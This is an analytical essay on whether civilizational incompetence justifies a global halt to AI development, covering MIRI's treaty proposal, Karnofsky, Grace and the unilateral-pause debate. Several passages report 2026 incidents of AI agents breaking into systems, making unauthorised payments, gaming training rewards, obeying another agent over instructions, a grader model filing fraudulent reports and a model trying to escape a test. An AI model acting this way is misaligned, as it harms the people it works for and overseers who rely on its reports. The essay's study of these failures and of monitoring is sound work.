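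### Failures the companies found and published

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate the July break-in independently. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A company that publishes 19 failures may well be more careful than one that publishes none, and counting disclosures against it gives other companies a reason not to disclose their own.

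The companies also made changes. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates them with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

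This reply challenges premise 3 by showing that companies can notice and correct their failures. It also depends on rejecting premise 2, at least in part, because correction helps only if companies learn the lessons before a failure that nobody can correct. Slow detection is a serious weakness in the reply. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and OpenAI took more than two months to discover that on June 26 a model had made a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet. Such delays are tolerable with today's models, which have done limited damage, but would not be with a system that could use the time to make itself impossible to stop.

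Disclosure also covers only what companies catch and choose to report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports and warns that companies may have missed or withheld far worse incidents. Outside inspection could narrow this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

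The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model to build new safeguards and for explaining why. But he pointed out that safeguards don't fix the underlying fault if the model will still get round its instructions whenever it can. In OpenAI's tests, for example, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the computer systems around them when given the setup and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. This is a big improvement, but in a familiar situation. One alignment researcher compares results like this to a car's 99.99% reliability on a warm, dry indoor track, which is little evidence of how it will handle at speed in freezing rain.

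The same researcher used to work alongside engineers who built instruments for extreme conditions, including a sensor for a probe that would fly through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test the sensor against heat and radiation, but it had to work once it reached the sun. Human institutions can therefore succeed at something like the first critical try. But those engineers could specify exactly what their sensor was supposed to do, and nobody, including a more careful AI company, can do that for an AI meant to invent and run new businesses on its own.

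### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, shares much of the bleak view of AI companies. In 2023 he predicted that society's handling of AI risk would look like a "dumpster fire", with imperfect security, standards that companies could game, and reckless people inside even the best labs. He thought humanity might avoid an AI takeover anyway, and called this "success without dignity". The phrase alludes to Yudkowsky's April Fools' post, which suggested that people who expected to lose could at least die with more dignity.

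Karnofsky thought AI systems of roughly human ability might turn out safe with no special effort if they learned mainly by imitating human writing and training seldom rewarded them for deceiving anyone. Companies could improve the odds with fairly simple measures, such as training some AIs to find faults in others or attacking their own systems to find weaknesses. These measures might fail against a superintelligence, but an AI of human ability might not be clever enough to defeat them. Safe systems could then outnumber unsafe ones and help people keep the unsafe ones in check.

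Karnofsky compares this to a bednet with large holes, which may still keep someone from getting malaria. He adds that smallpox eradication and other great successes looked chaotic up close. One reader objected that people who introduce a powerful technology have almost never shown much foresight, citing the social media and food industries. Karnofsky already concedes the lack of foresight but denies that it must end in catastrophe.

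His argument against premise 3 is that the task may require less competence than Yudkowsky thinks. In the formula, he accepts a low *c* but doubts that *d* is so high, and he says that we are not stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve. He also challenges premise 2, since people might be able to correct the early systems and use them to make later ones safer.

Some of the luck he hoped for has not lasted. He found the models of early 2023 reassuring partly because they had received only "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning", and he guessed that this would change for the worse. Mills reports that reinforcement learning is now one of the main causes of rapid progress, and that better models have become better at gaming its rewards. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during a training run behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that the training reinforced it.

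The evidence on using AIs to monitor other AIs is mixed. During the break-in, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it when another agent told it to. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, tested afterwards on records of the incident, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. But on October 6 a different OpenAI model, used by the company as a grader, tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. Such checks catch a good deal, as Karnofsky expected, but some of the models doing the checking also need to be monitored.

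Karnofsky's conclusion is also modest. He argues that the chance of avoiding takeover is "nontrivial," by which he means over 10%. That is enough to reject Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, but a person could accept it and still want a halt. Even Aaronson, who would tolerate a 2% risk of catastrophe, would need 49 to 1 odds of success before going ahead, so a company with 1 to 1 odds would have to improve them 49-fold.

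## Whether governments that fail at safety could enforce a halt

If AI companies won't stop by themselves, only governments have the power to stop them. On the competence reading, governments perform poorly, yet its premise 4 requires them to find the world's AI chips, police their use for years, and get rivals such as the United States and China to accept each other's inspectors. It seems odd to expect a civilization too inept to solve alignment to run a worldwide ban.

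Governments competent enough to enforce a halt might also be competent enough to regulate AI companies properly, which might make a halt unnecessary. Advocates of a halt therefore need to show that stopping AI takes a different kind of competence from aligning it, and that governments have more of the first kind.

### How Yudkowsky came round to governments

Yudkowsky used to raise much the same objection. In an invitation-only online chat in September 2021, a participant asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties, and he said technical. He thought that even if a handful of leading projects cooperated, they could not align an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else before a less careful group caught up, which might take three months to two years.

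The participant answered that this sounded like humanity failing to agree not to build the thing. Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world that shut down its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that. So he called the problem technical partly because he had already ruled out the political solution.

Someone else asked about spreading public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky expected this to cause a delay of two years at most, which would be useless without a solution at the end. He also worried that officials would turn the fear into a reason to build AGI first, so that the right side would win, and he thought a government project would be much more hopeless than DeepMind. When a participant noted that public opposition had slowed the genetic modification of humans, he replied that it had also blocked the good uses and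 driven the science abroad.

In point 4 of his 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He predicted that within two years of the leading group becoming able to destroy the world, five other groups would be able to as well. He argued that if every powerful group held back, that would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

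His preferred solution was a "pivotal act", a single large task that an aligned AI would carry out to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He used this example to show how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a recommendation.

Nine months later, he argued in TIME that governments should use law and force to do much of what he had wanted an aligned AI to do. By then, MIRI's research had largely failed, and even an unlikely halt looked better than the alternatives.

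Later proposals come closer to the exception in point 4. In TIME, Yudkowsky wanted to lower the cap on computing power as algorithms improved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, would also restrict research that improves algorithms. The team admits that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggests building up to it in stages.

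### What a treaty would need

Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. Its main provisions are these:

| Requirement | What the coalition would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Forbid new training runs above 10^24 operations, and approve and monitor those above 10^22 | Better algorithms make smaller runs more capable |
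| Chip monitoring | Locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and allow only small groups of chips outside monitored sites | Owners may hide chips they already have |
| Limits on research | Forbid work on more capable general AI, but exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars | Ideas are easy to copy and hide |
| Inspection | Station inspectors at data centres, interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers | Inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets |
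| Penalties | Start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then disrupt the forbidden project by other means | Punishing a great power could start a war |

The proposed training limit is 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, high-end AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, all sixteen would need about two years to reach the training limit, so a hidden group of chips this size would not be very dangerous at first.

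Training runs small enough to need no approval would become more dangerous as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a run that needs no approval could then match the ability of a run forbidden today. Officials would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers, which the team thinks would be wrong even if it were possible. The plan therefore needs limits on research, which the team hopes to manage because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

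MIRI's *Summary*, an April 2026 guide to four ways the world might respond to advanced AI, mentions the START treaties on nuclear weapons and the much less successful Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as precedents for agreements that let rivals monitor and limit each other.

The first START treaty, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules. They exchanged data and sent inspectors to each other's bases, and the United States and Russia both met the limits by the 2001 deadline. A treaty can evidently work even between governments that have distrusted each other for decades and have sometimes been careless with their own weapons.

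The Washington treaty capped the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The cap held for more than a decade, but navies put their effort into cruisers, because the treaty limited their size and not their number. Japan came to resent its smaller share of battleships. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed two years later.

An AI treaty could fail in both ways. A cap on computing power would push developers towards better algorithms, as the cap on battleships pushed navies towards cruisers. A country might also leave if it thought the terms unfair, and the proposal would have the United States give up its lead. START was easier in this respect, because each side kept enough warheads to deter the other. A government has a strong reason to leave a treaty if it expects superintelligence to give it control of the world, but no reason if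 it expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Whether the treaty lasts may depend more on which outcome leaders expect than on how well inspectors work.

Research is harder to inspect than ships or missiles. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had joined it, secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. A secret AI project would be easier to find as long as it needed thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but that advantage would shrink if researchers discovered methods that needed much less.

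### Whether stopping is easier than aligning

Stopping AI takes less understanding than aligning it. An inspector can count chips without knowing what happens inside a neural network, and governments have long experience of counting, taxing and licensing things. To judge an alignment method, governments would need to be able to tell good alignment work from bad, an ability Yudkowsky thinks the whole field lacks. Inspectors can also recover from some mistakes. If they miss a hidden cluster this year, they may find it next year, provided nobody has used it to build something fatal first.

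The chip supply also makes a halt easier to enforce, because governments can watch a handful of factories instead of every computer in the world. MIRI calls this supply chain brittle and warns that monitoring will become much less promising if the chain expands before monitoring begins. The same governments would therefore find a halt easier to enforce now than in ten years, even if they remained just as competent.

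Stopping is harder in other ways. Researchers might need to solve alignment only once, but governments would have to renew a halt every year through elections, wars and changes of leader. A treaty with a 95% chance of surviving each year would have about a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. With a 99% chance each year, that rises to about 74%. A treaty that collapsed sooner would still have gained some time, though its collapse might start a race with better algorithms and more chips.

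Nearly every country also has to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years. Scher and colleagues think the two countries could bring in almost everyone else with a mixture of benefits and sanctions. That is plausible for most countries, but less so for a nuclear power that suspects the halt is a way to keep it weak.

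Premise 4 is therefore more convincing about starting a halt than about sustaining one for decades. A civilization that is bad at judging science can still be good at controlling a scarce product for several years.

### What governments do with warnings

Governments probably wouldn't sign such a treaty until something frightened them. MIRI suggests that an AI disaster might act as a "warning shot", leading first to a short pause and then to a long one, but that warning may never come. It therefore wants governments to build its proposed "off switch" beforehand, which they could do without agreeing that a halt is necessary.

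People often hope that if AI improves gradually, institutions will learn from small problems, act on early signs and agree in time that the danger is serious. In May 2020, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had given institutions all these chances and that most had failed to use them. Some countries had learned from the SARS outbreak of 2003, but the lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. She concluded that gradual progress in AI should not reassure anyone unless institutions improved.

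In 2022 Soares argued that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. His main example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Whether or not such work caused the pandemic, it could cause another. Few people had a financial stake in it, and millions of people had just died of a new virus, yet governments had not agreed to ban it. Soares thought they would find AI much harder to ban, because large companies would resist.

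In May 2025 the US government suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. This counts somewhat against Soares's argument, but the suspension came five years after the pandemic began, covered only one country's funding and did not ban the work itself.

The pandemic also showed that governments can stop things when they are frightened enough. In March 2020 many of them closed borders, schools and businesses within days, despite the enormous disruption. They acted late and crudely, in response to hospitals visibly filling up. A similar response might be enough to begin a halt after an AI disaster that most people survived, but it would not help if the first unmistakable sign of danger came too late for anyone to act.

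The Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents of 2026 were the closest AI has come to producing a warning shot. So far governments have mostly responded by asking companies for information, through the White House's deadline for outside audits and through state laws. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, but only from 2028. None of these laws limits how capable a model a company may train. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, so those laws were not responses to the break-in.

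This fits Soares's prediction fairly well, but it is weak evidence about how governments would react to something worse. The incidents did little lasting harm, and less than six months have passed since July, whereas negotiators worked on the first START treaty for nine years. A government would also need audits and incident reports if it later decided to stop AI, so a halt advocate can count them as a small step towards the off switch.

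### How officials could know the advocates are right

Officials would also have to believe the people calling for a halt. Wei Dai doubted that a civilization unable to judge alignment work could judge Yudkowsky's warning.

Dai suggested also giving governments other reasons to slow down, such as that people might not be wise enough to hold the power an obedient superintelligence would give them. He feared that if alignment seemed to advance over the next few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to anything else it said about AI. This could happen even if the progress was an illusion, since on Yudkowsky's account most people could not tell.

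MIRI's staff answered that they did not rely on a single argument, but wanted to give the reason that actually persuaded them and accept the damage if it proved wrong. One said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time. They also thought that warnings about misuse could backfire, because an official who believes bad people could control a superintelligence may decide that good people should build one first. Yudkowsky had feared something similar in 2021.

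MIRI's other reply is that officials can at least see that the problem is unsolved. This makes sense because they don't have to settle the scientific question before acting. An inspector can close a bridge because nobody can show that it is safe, without proving that it will fall. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least that chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, a result officials can read without being able to judge alignment research.

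But the survey doesn't show that a halt would reduce the danger, or that no milder measure would be enough. Officials would still need advice on both points, and the experts who agree about the risk disagree about the remedy. Officials would also have to resist pressure for years from companies claiming to have solved the problem, which requires more judgement than saying no at the start.

### Pessimism about coordination

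In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that people dismiss a halt too quickly. She mocks the double standard of some people worried about AI, who would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine because the task was important and they were very clever, but thought it delusional to try to coordinate with a lot of other people. By her argument, someone who calls a halt impossible may be more pessimistic about civilization than someone who demands one.

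She lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. The Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have restricted nuclear power and genetically modified food. Almost no country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though no explicit international agreement prevents either. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

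Several of these cases suggest that a badly run society can be good at stopping things. The agency that blocked the strep A trials also took years to approve the fish-oil feed described in *Inadequate Equilibria*. A bureaucracy that gets blamed for the harm it allows, but seldom for the good it prevents, will tend to refuse permission. If governments treated frontier AI the same way, they might enforce a halt partly because of the faults that make them bad at other things.

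The comparison has limits. Vaccine researchers had far less political power than AI companies have. When France and China built nuclear power stations, the countries that held back weren't harmed. The gene-editing case was a breach, but everyone survived it. Grace's examples refute the idea that people always build whatever is profitable, but they don't show that people can keep a technology from being built anywhere for decades.

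She also thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a world government holding everyone to a bargain they would rather break. Almost nobody eats sand, and nobody has to enforce this, because people know it would be bad for them. If leaders came to see superintelligence the same way, they would need much less policing. But they would first have to be persuaded, and some would probably remain unconvinced.

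Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are among the people who seem trapped in the AI race while warning about its dangers. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, notes that these four are rich, powerful and clever, and that one of them was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making alliances. She asks whether they could really fail to arrange a pause if they all wanted one, and what stops them from talking to China's leader. Part of the answer is that each of them also wants to win, and that other companies would gain if the four stopped. But her question is fair, because nobody can show that a bargain is impossible when the people best placed to make it have hardly tried.

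Grace (2026) disagrees with the younger Yudkowsky about the public. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she says that some people imagine the public as a wild god that nobody should wake, but she thinks involving it is not very dangerous. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely would weigh these harms differently, and anyone who fears a race between governments would worry more about the wrong kind of regulation than about too much of it.

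### Critics who trust governments less than the advocates do

A person can share the advocates' low opinion of governments and reject a halt for that reason. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium, 2025), Landau-Taylor argues that American institutions are getting worse. He thinks the Eisenhower administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. On this view, delaying AI by five or ten years would leave it to less competent people. If he believed AGI was coming during the present decline, he would want it sooner.

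So doubt about civilization supports a halt only if delay makes things better. Landau-Taylor says that advocates of a halt can't explain why it would, except for Yudkowsky, who plans to make people smarter first. This is too harsh, since alignment researchers would have more time to work even if officials grew less able. But he would probably expect research to decline too, because he describes universities as full of fraud. He recommends improving institutions directly, which would help whenever AGI arrived. That advice is hard to dispute if there is plenty of time. In January 2025 he wrote that there was no good reason to think AGI was coming soon, but this was easier to defend before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

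He also predicts that the American government, once convinced that AI will decide the future, will develop it for the military. He cites the advocates' own record as evidence. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and OpenAI's founders took inspiration from Yudkowsky's arguments about how powerful AI could become. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement why their warnings wouldn't speed up the research, and neither had much of an answer.

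This may be the most serious practical objection to the advocates' campaign, and MIRI includes an American race for superintelligence among its four possible futures. But Landau-Taylor overstates his case when he says the government has responded this way to every powerful technology for a hundred years. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American programme to develop them. He could do so partly because the country had nuclear weapons. Officials who think of superintelligence as a better bomb will probably want it, and advocates have to persuade them that nobody could control it.

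*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects to the power that enforcement would require. The book proposes that nobody own more than eight of the best chips without oversight, and that an international coalition destroy rogue data centres, by airstrike if necessary. The reviewer calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and expects the plan to put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

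The reviewer has more faith in parts of civilization that nobody designed. People grew food for thousands of years without understanding biochemistry, and markets coordinate millions of people although no one fully understands or controls them. A superintelligence could not reliably predict markets, societies and ecosystems either, which is a reasonable ground for doubting that it would be all-powerful. However, the reviewer also says that language models can't pursue goals or act in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

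Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because whoever built an aligned superintelligence, possibly between one and ten people, would hold unrivalled power. They would reduce the risk of abuse with narrow legal powers and shared control between countries. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, but this is unlikely to reassure people who object to surveillance.

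Some critics fear that a body able to enforce a global halt could become a permanent worldwide tyranny. This is nearly the opposite of the objection that governments are too incompetent. Advocates need governments that can find a small hidden group of chips anywhere on Earth and won't use the same powers for anything else. A society that is good at finding the chips could still be bad at limiting how those powers are used.

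### Stopping without waiting for others

Most proposals for a halt are meant to bind everyone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of opponents who keep asking what happens when China races ahead, even after the supporter has explained that both countries would stop training new models. The supporter readily admits that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

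In the autumn of 2026, people who favour a worldwide halt began arguing about whether anyone should stop before one is in place. Alexander coined the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and argued against the idea. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously should stop regardless of what their rivals do, their worried employees should resign, and a country that understands the danger should restrict AI on its own.

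Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen. He thinks much of the remaining hope lies in Plan C, in which the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe at the last moment. He opposes SURA because it would take those companies out of the race and leave the others to build superintelligence.

A formula shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *h* be the chance that a worldwide halt takes hold, *s* the chance of survival if it does, and *a* the chance of survival if it does not. The overall chance of survival is

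P = hs + (1 − h)a

The numbers in the table are invented. In both cases *s* is 80%. When the careful companies stop alone, they double *h* from 5% to 10% but also lower *a*.

| View of the companies | *a* if they race | *a* if they stop alone | *P* if they race | *P* if they stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly hopeful | 30% | 25% | 32.5% | 30.5% |
| Nearly hopeless | 2% | 1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

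Two people with the same opinion of governments can disagree about SURA because they have different opinions of the careful companies. Someone fairly hopeful about those companies should want them to keep going, while someone who thinks they will almost certainly fail should want them to stop. Whether they should stop also depends on whether stopping alone makes a worldwide halt more likely, and there is little evidence that it does.

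Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that companies can take costly precautions only if they have a lead, so if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He is far less worried than Alexander's other readers because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

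*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. A company could stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. In the formula, *a* would fall by much less. Irving also points out that a company can define a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. The company would still have to decide whether its rivals had stopped, and he admits that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

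Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's doubts about a worldwide pause are Alexander's best argument. He is unsure, but he still expects reasonable forms of SURA to help on balance, even if no such pause follows. He also thinks people who quit and raise the alarm obviously draw attention to the danger.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to Plan C itself. He thinks it is equivalent to openly calling for American dominance, because in both cases people decide they are the good guys and should therefore get there first. He reminds Alexander of an essay in which Alexander recommended weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument. Racing works equally well for anyone with enough chips. Buterin's criticism is strongest where companies would judge their own carefulness, since their rivals can judge themselves careful too.

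*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he had repeatedly said he preferred a mutual pause including governments. His second choice was a pause among the most careful companies, and he accepted that they might fail to arrange one.

The history of biological weapons offers some support to both sides. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969, and an international convention against them followed within three years, as supporters of SURA would hope. But Alexander would fear a repeat of what the Soviet Union did, which was to join the convention and secretly expand its programme.

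## Whether the hard problem and the weak civilization can be told apart

Yudkowsky's answer in the online chat of September 2021 counts more directly against the competence reading than almost any of his other statements. He attributed his grim outlook to "technical difficulties" rather than social ones, and added that everybody would still die even if the social situation were "vastly improved".

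When a participant pressed him, he replied that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind", and narrowed his claim: "Relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem." He had assumed the highest level of coordination he found plausible and let only the technical side vary, so he could only conclude that the problem was technical.

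Much of the same chat was about social failure. Yudkowsky described the time remaining before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing, because publications earn them status and higher salaries. He had described this kind of trap in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thought it futile to wish for everyone to act against their incentives, and wanted DeepMind to let people keep discoveries private without losing promotions. In a preface he added that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, and that at least some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. His pessimism was about what would happen once the technology had spread further.

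By 2023 Yudkowsky had become slightly more hopeful about coordination. In his TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wrote that he felt a "tiny flash of hope" because people outside the industry often respond to their first warning about extinction by suggesting that maybe nobody should build AGI. If a halt is plausible, then by his own 2021 wording the problem is at least partly social, although alignment has become no easier.

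His 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster ends with a similar mixture. In point 42 he complained that there was no plan, and wrote that worlds that survive would have had a written one decades earlier. In point 43 he imagined that in such worlds, half the people going into string theory work on alignment instead and make real progress. Anyone there who points out a possible lethal problem gets either a plan for solving it or a reason why it won't arise, whereas people on Earth, he wrote, shrug and say they will wait for experimental evidence.

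So far this is a strong statement of the competence reading. But he added that "a lot of those better worlds will die anyways" because it is hard to solve something like this on the first try.

An earlier point in Yudkowsky's list helps explain how a decent civilization could fail. Young scientists usually start out too optimistic, see their theories fail, and become cynical veterans who can warn the next generation. His example is the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, whose organisers expected a carefully chosen group to make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Science can recover from such mistakes when people survive them, so a society's scientific institutions could be healthy by every ordinary standard and still be unsuited to a problem where the first failure is fatal.

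### What nature sets and what people can change

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith 2025) separates two things that decide whether humanity avoids disaster. The "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that make alignment easy or hard, such as which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme against its makers. These facts are fixed, though nobody knows them yet. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which a civilization would avoid losing control, either by gaining the main benefits of superintelligence safely or by giving some of them up.

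Carlsmith breaks competence down into making AI safe, judging how risky a system is, and holding back when the risk is too high. He thinks a healthy, well-run society will be better at all three.

His definition measures competence by the range of problems a civilization would survive, so competence is relative to difficulty. Likewise, the logistic formula for a project's chance of success uses only competence minus difficulty. With a competence of 3 and a difficulty of 7, the chance is about 2%. Either raising competence to 7 or lowering difficulty to 3 would bring it to 50%, so neither number is the sole cause of the low chance.

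When a failure has two causes, people often take one for granted and blame the other. Suppose a swimmer who can manage one kilometre drowns in a channel two kilometres wide. The coach may blame the training and the harbour master the width of the channel, and both have a point. In 2021 Yudkowsky took Earth's poor coordination for granted and blamed the difficulty of the problem. Carlsmith takes that difficulty for granted and looks for ways to improve civilization, since people can change that.

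An advocate of a halt can therefore call the danger technical and the remedy social without contradiction. In spring 2026, for example, Yudkowsky published two essays three weeks apart, "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction" and "Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

Part of what Yudkowsky calls a technical difficulty is the behaviour of the society that faces it. Companies choose which training methods to use, though nature may determine which of them produce deceptive systems. Of the two conditions that make Yudkowsky pessimistic, the lack of retries comes mostly from what a superintelligence could do, but the lack of time comes mostly from people, who keep making chips and publishing better algorithms.

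### Dividing the blame

Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, and a civilization is either competent or inept. The table gives two invented sets of survival chances. The two sets match in the best and worst cases and differ in between.

| Alignment | Civilization | Technical version | Social version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Competent | 99% | 99% |
| Easy | Inept | 90% | 60% |
| Hard | Competent | 50% | 90% |
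| Hard | Inept | 2% | 2% |

An inept civilization with a hard problem has a 2% chance in both versions, 97 percentage points below the best case. Its members could know that figure exactly and still not know which version was true. To find out, they would have to see how a different civilization handled the same problem, or how their own handled an easier one, and nobody can rerun history to make those comparisons.

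If we change one factor at a time, how the 97 points divide between them depends on which we change first. In the technical version, making alignment hard takes away 49 points, and then making the civilization inept takes away another 48. In the reverse order, ineptitude takes away only 9 points and the hard problem takes away 88. One reasonable compromise is to average each factor's effect over both settings of the other. Economists call the result the Shapley value and use it to divide shared costs.

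| Points lost | Technical version | Social version |
|---|---|---|
| To a hard problem, if the civilization is competent | 49 | 9 |
| To a hard problem, if the civilization is inept | 88 | 58 |
| **To a hard problem, on average** | **68.5** | **33.5** |
| To ineptitude, if the problem is easy | 9 | 39 |
| To ineptitude, if the problem is hard | 48 | 88 |
| **To ineptitude, on average** | **28.5** | **63.5** |

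The technical version puts 68.5 of the 97 lost points on technology, while the social version puts 63.5 of them on civilization.

Yudkowsky's remark that many better worlds die anyway fits the technical version, in which even a competent civilization has only a 50% chance against a hard problem. Soares's view fits the social version better, since he regards alignment as a normal scientific problem that almost nobody is working on properly. He also expects officials to have trouble telling a real solution from a false one, so an inept civilization might well fail at an easy problem. Yet the two wrote a book together and want the same halt, so we can't tell from a call for a halt which version an advocate believes.

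Even if the problem is mainly technical, that is a poor reason to give up on improving institutions. Carlsmith calculates the overall chance of avoiding disaster by multiplying the probability of each problem profile by the chance of surviving it, then adding the results. In the technical version, someone who thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard would give an inept civilization a 46% chance and a competent one a 74.5% chance, a difference of 28.5 points. In the social version, the difference is 63.5 points. For someone certain that alignment is hard, competence adds 48 points in the technical version and 88 in the social one.

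Some evidence bears more on one factor than the other. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI knew how to monitor its agents' written reasoning but failed to do so, and the difficulty of alignment does little to explain that failure. When capable people work for years under good conditions and make no progress, a hard problem is a more likely explanation than a weak civilization. MIRI's failed research programme is some evidence that alignment is hard, though its staff were few and had similar ideas.

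The larger efforts at AI companies are harder to judge because they haven't finished. Reed (2026) summarises a podcast interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the new research organisation Resolution. Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level. If he is right, nobody can yet say with much confidence whether alignment belongs in the easy rows of the table or the hard ones.

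### A competent world that also halts

Yudkowsky's fiction describes in some detail a highly competent society on an alternative Earth called dath ilan, and *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects the relevant passages. The job of dath ilan's Keepers is to think carefully about dangerous ideas. A few generations before the story, the highest Keeper met in secret with the nine Legislators who head the government, and then with its 324 Representatives. She told them that the universe had proved "harsher and colder and more dangerous" than people had hoped.

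In Yudkowsky's fictional world of dath ilan, Civilization would have to slow or halt several major technologies and accept far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. About a fifth of the world's smart people would appear to retire or burn out, and would then work on a secret project under maximum security. In a mock confession that he came from dath ilan himself, Yudkowsky recalled that computing had stalled about ten years before he left, although the planet could probably have built faster chips.

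This is the hardest case for the competence reading, because if even a civilization this capable halts, incompetence can't be what makes a halt necessary. The Keeper puts the blame on the universe and none of it on society.

Civilization's incompetence can still explain much about the circumstances of a halt. Dath ilan's leaders act generations ahead, without a public campaign, and work enormously hard on alignment while progress in computing is halted. On Earth, the alignment field is small, and advocates are asking for a halt when they think little time remains and mostly expect governments to refuse. Their low opinion of civilization explains their alarm and their pessimism about the outcome better than it explains the policy they want.

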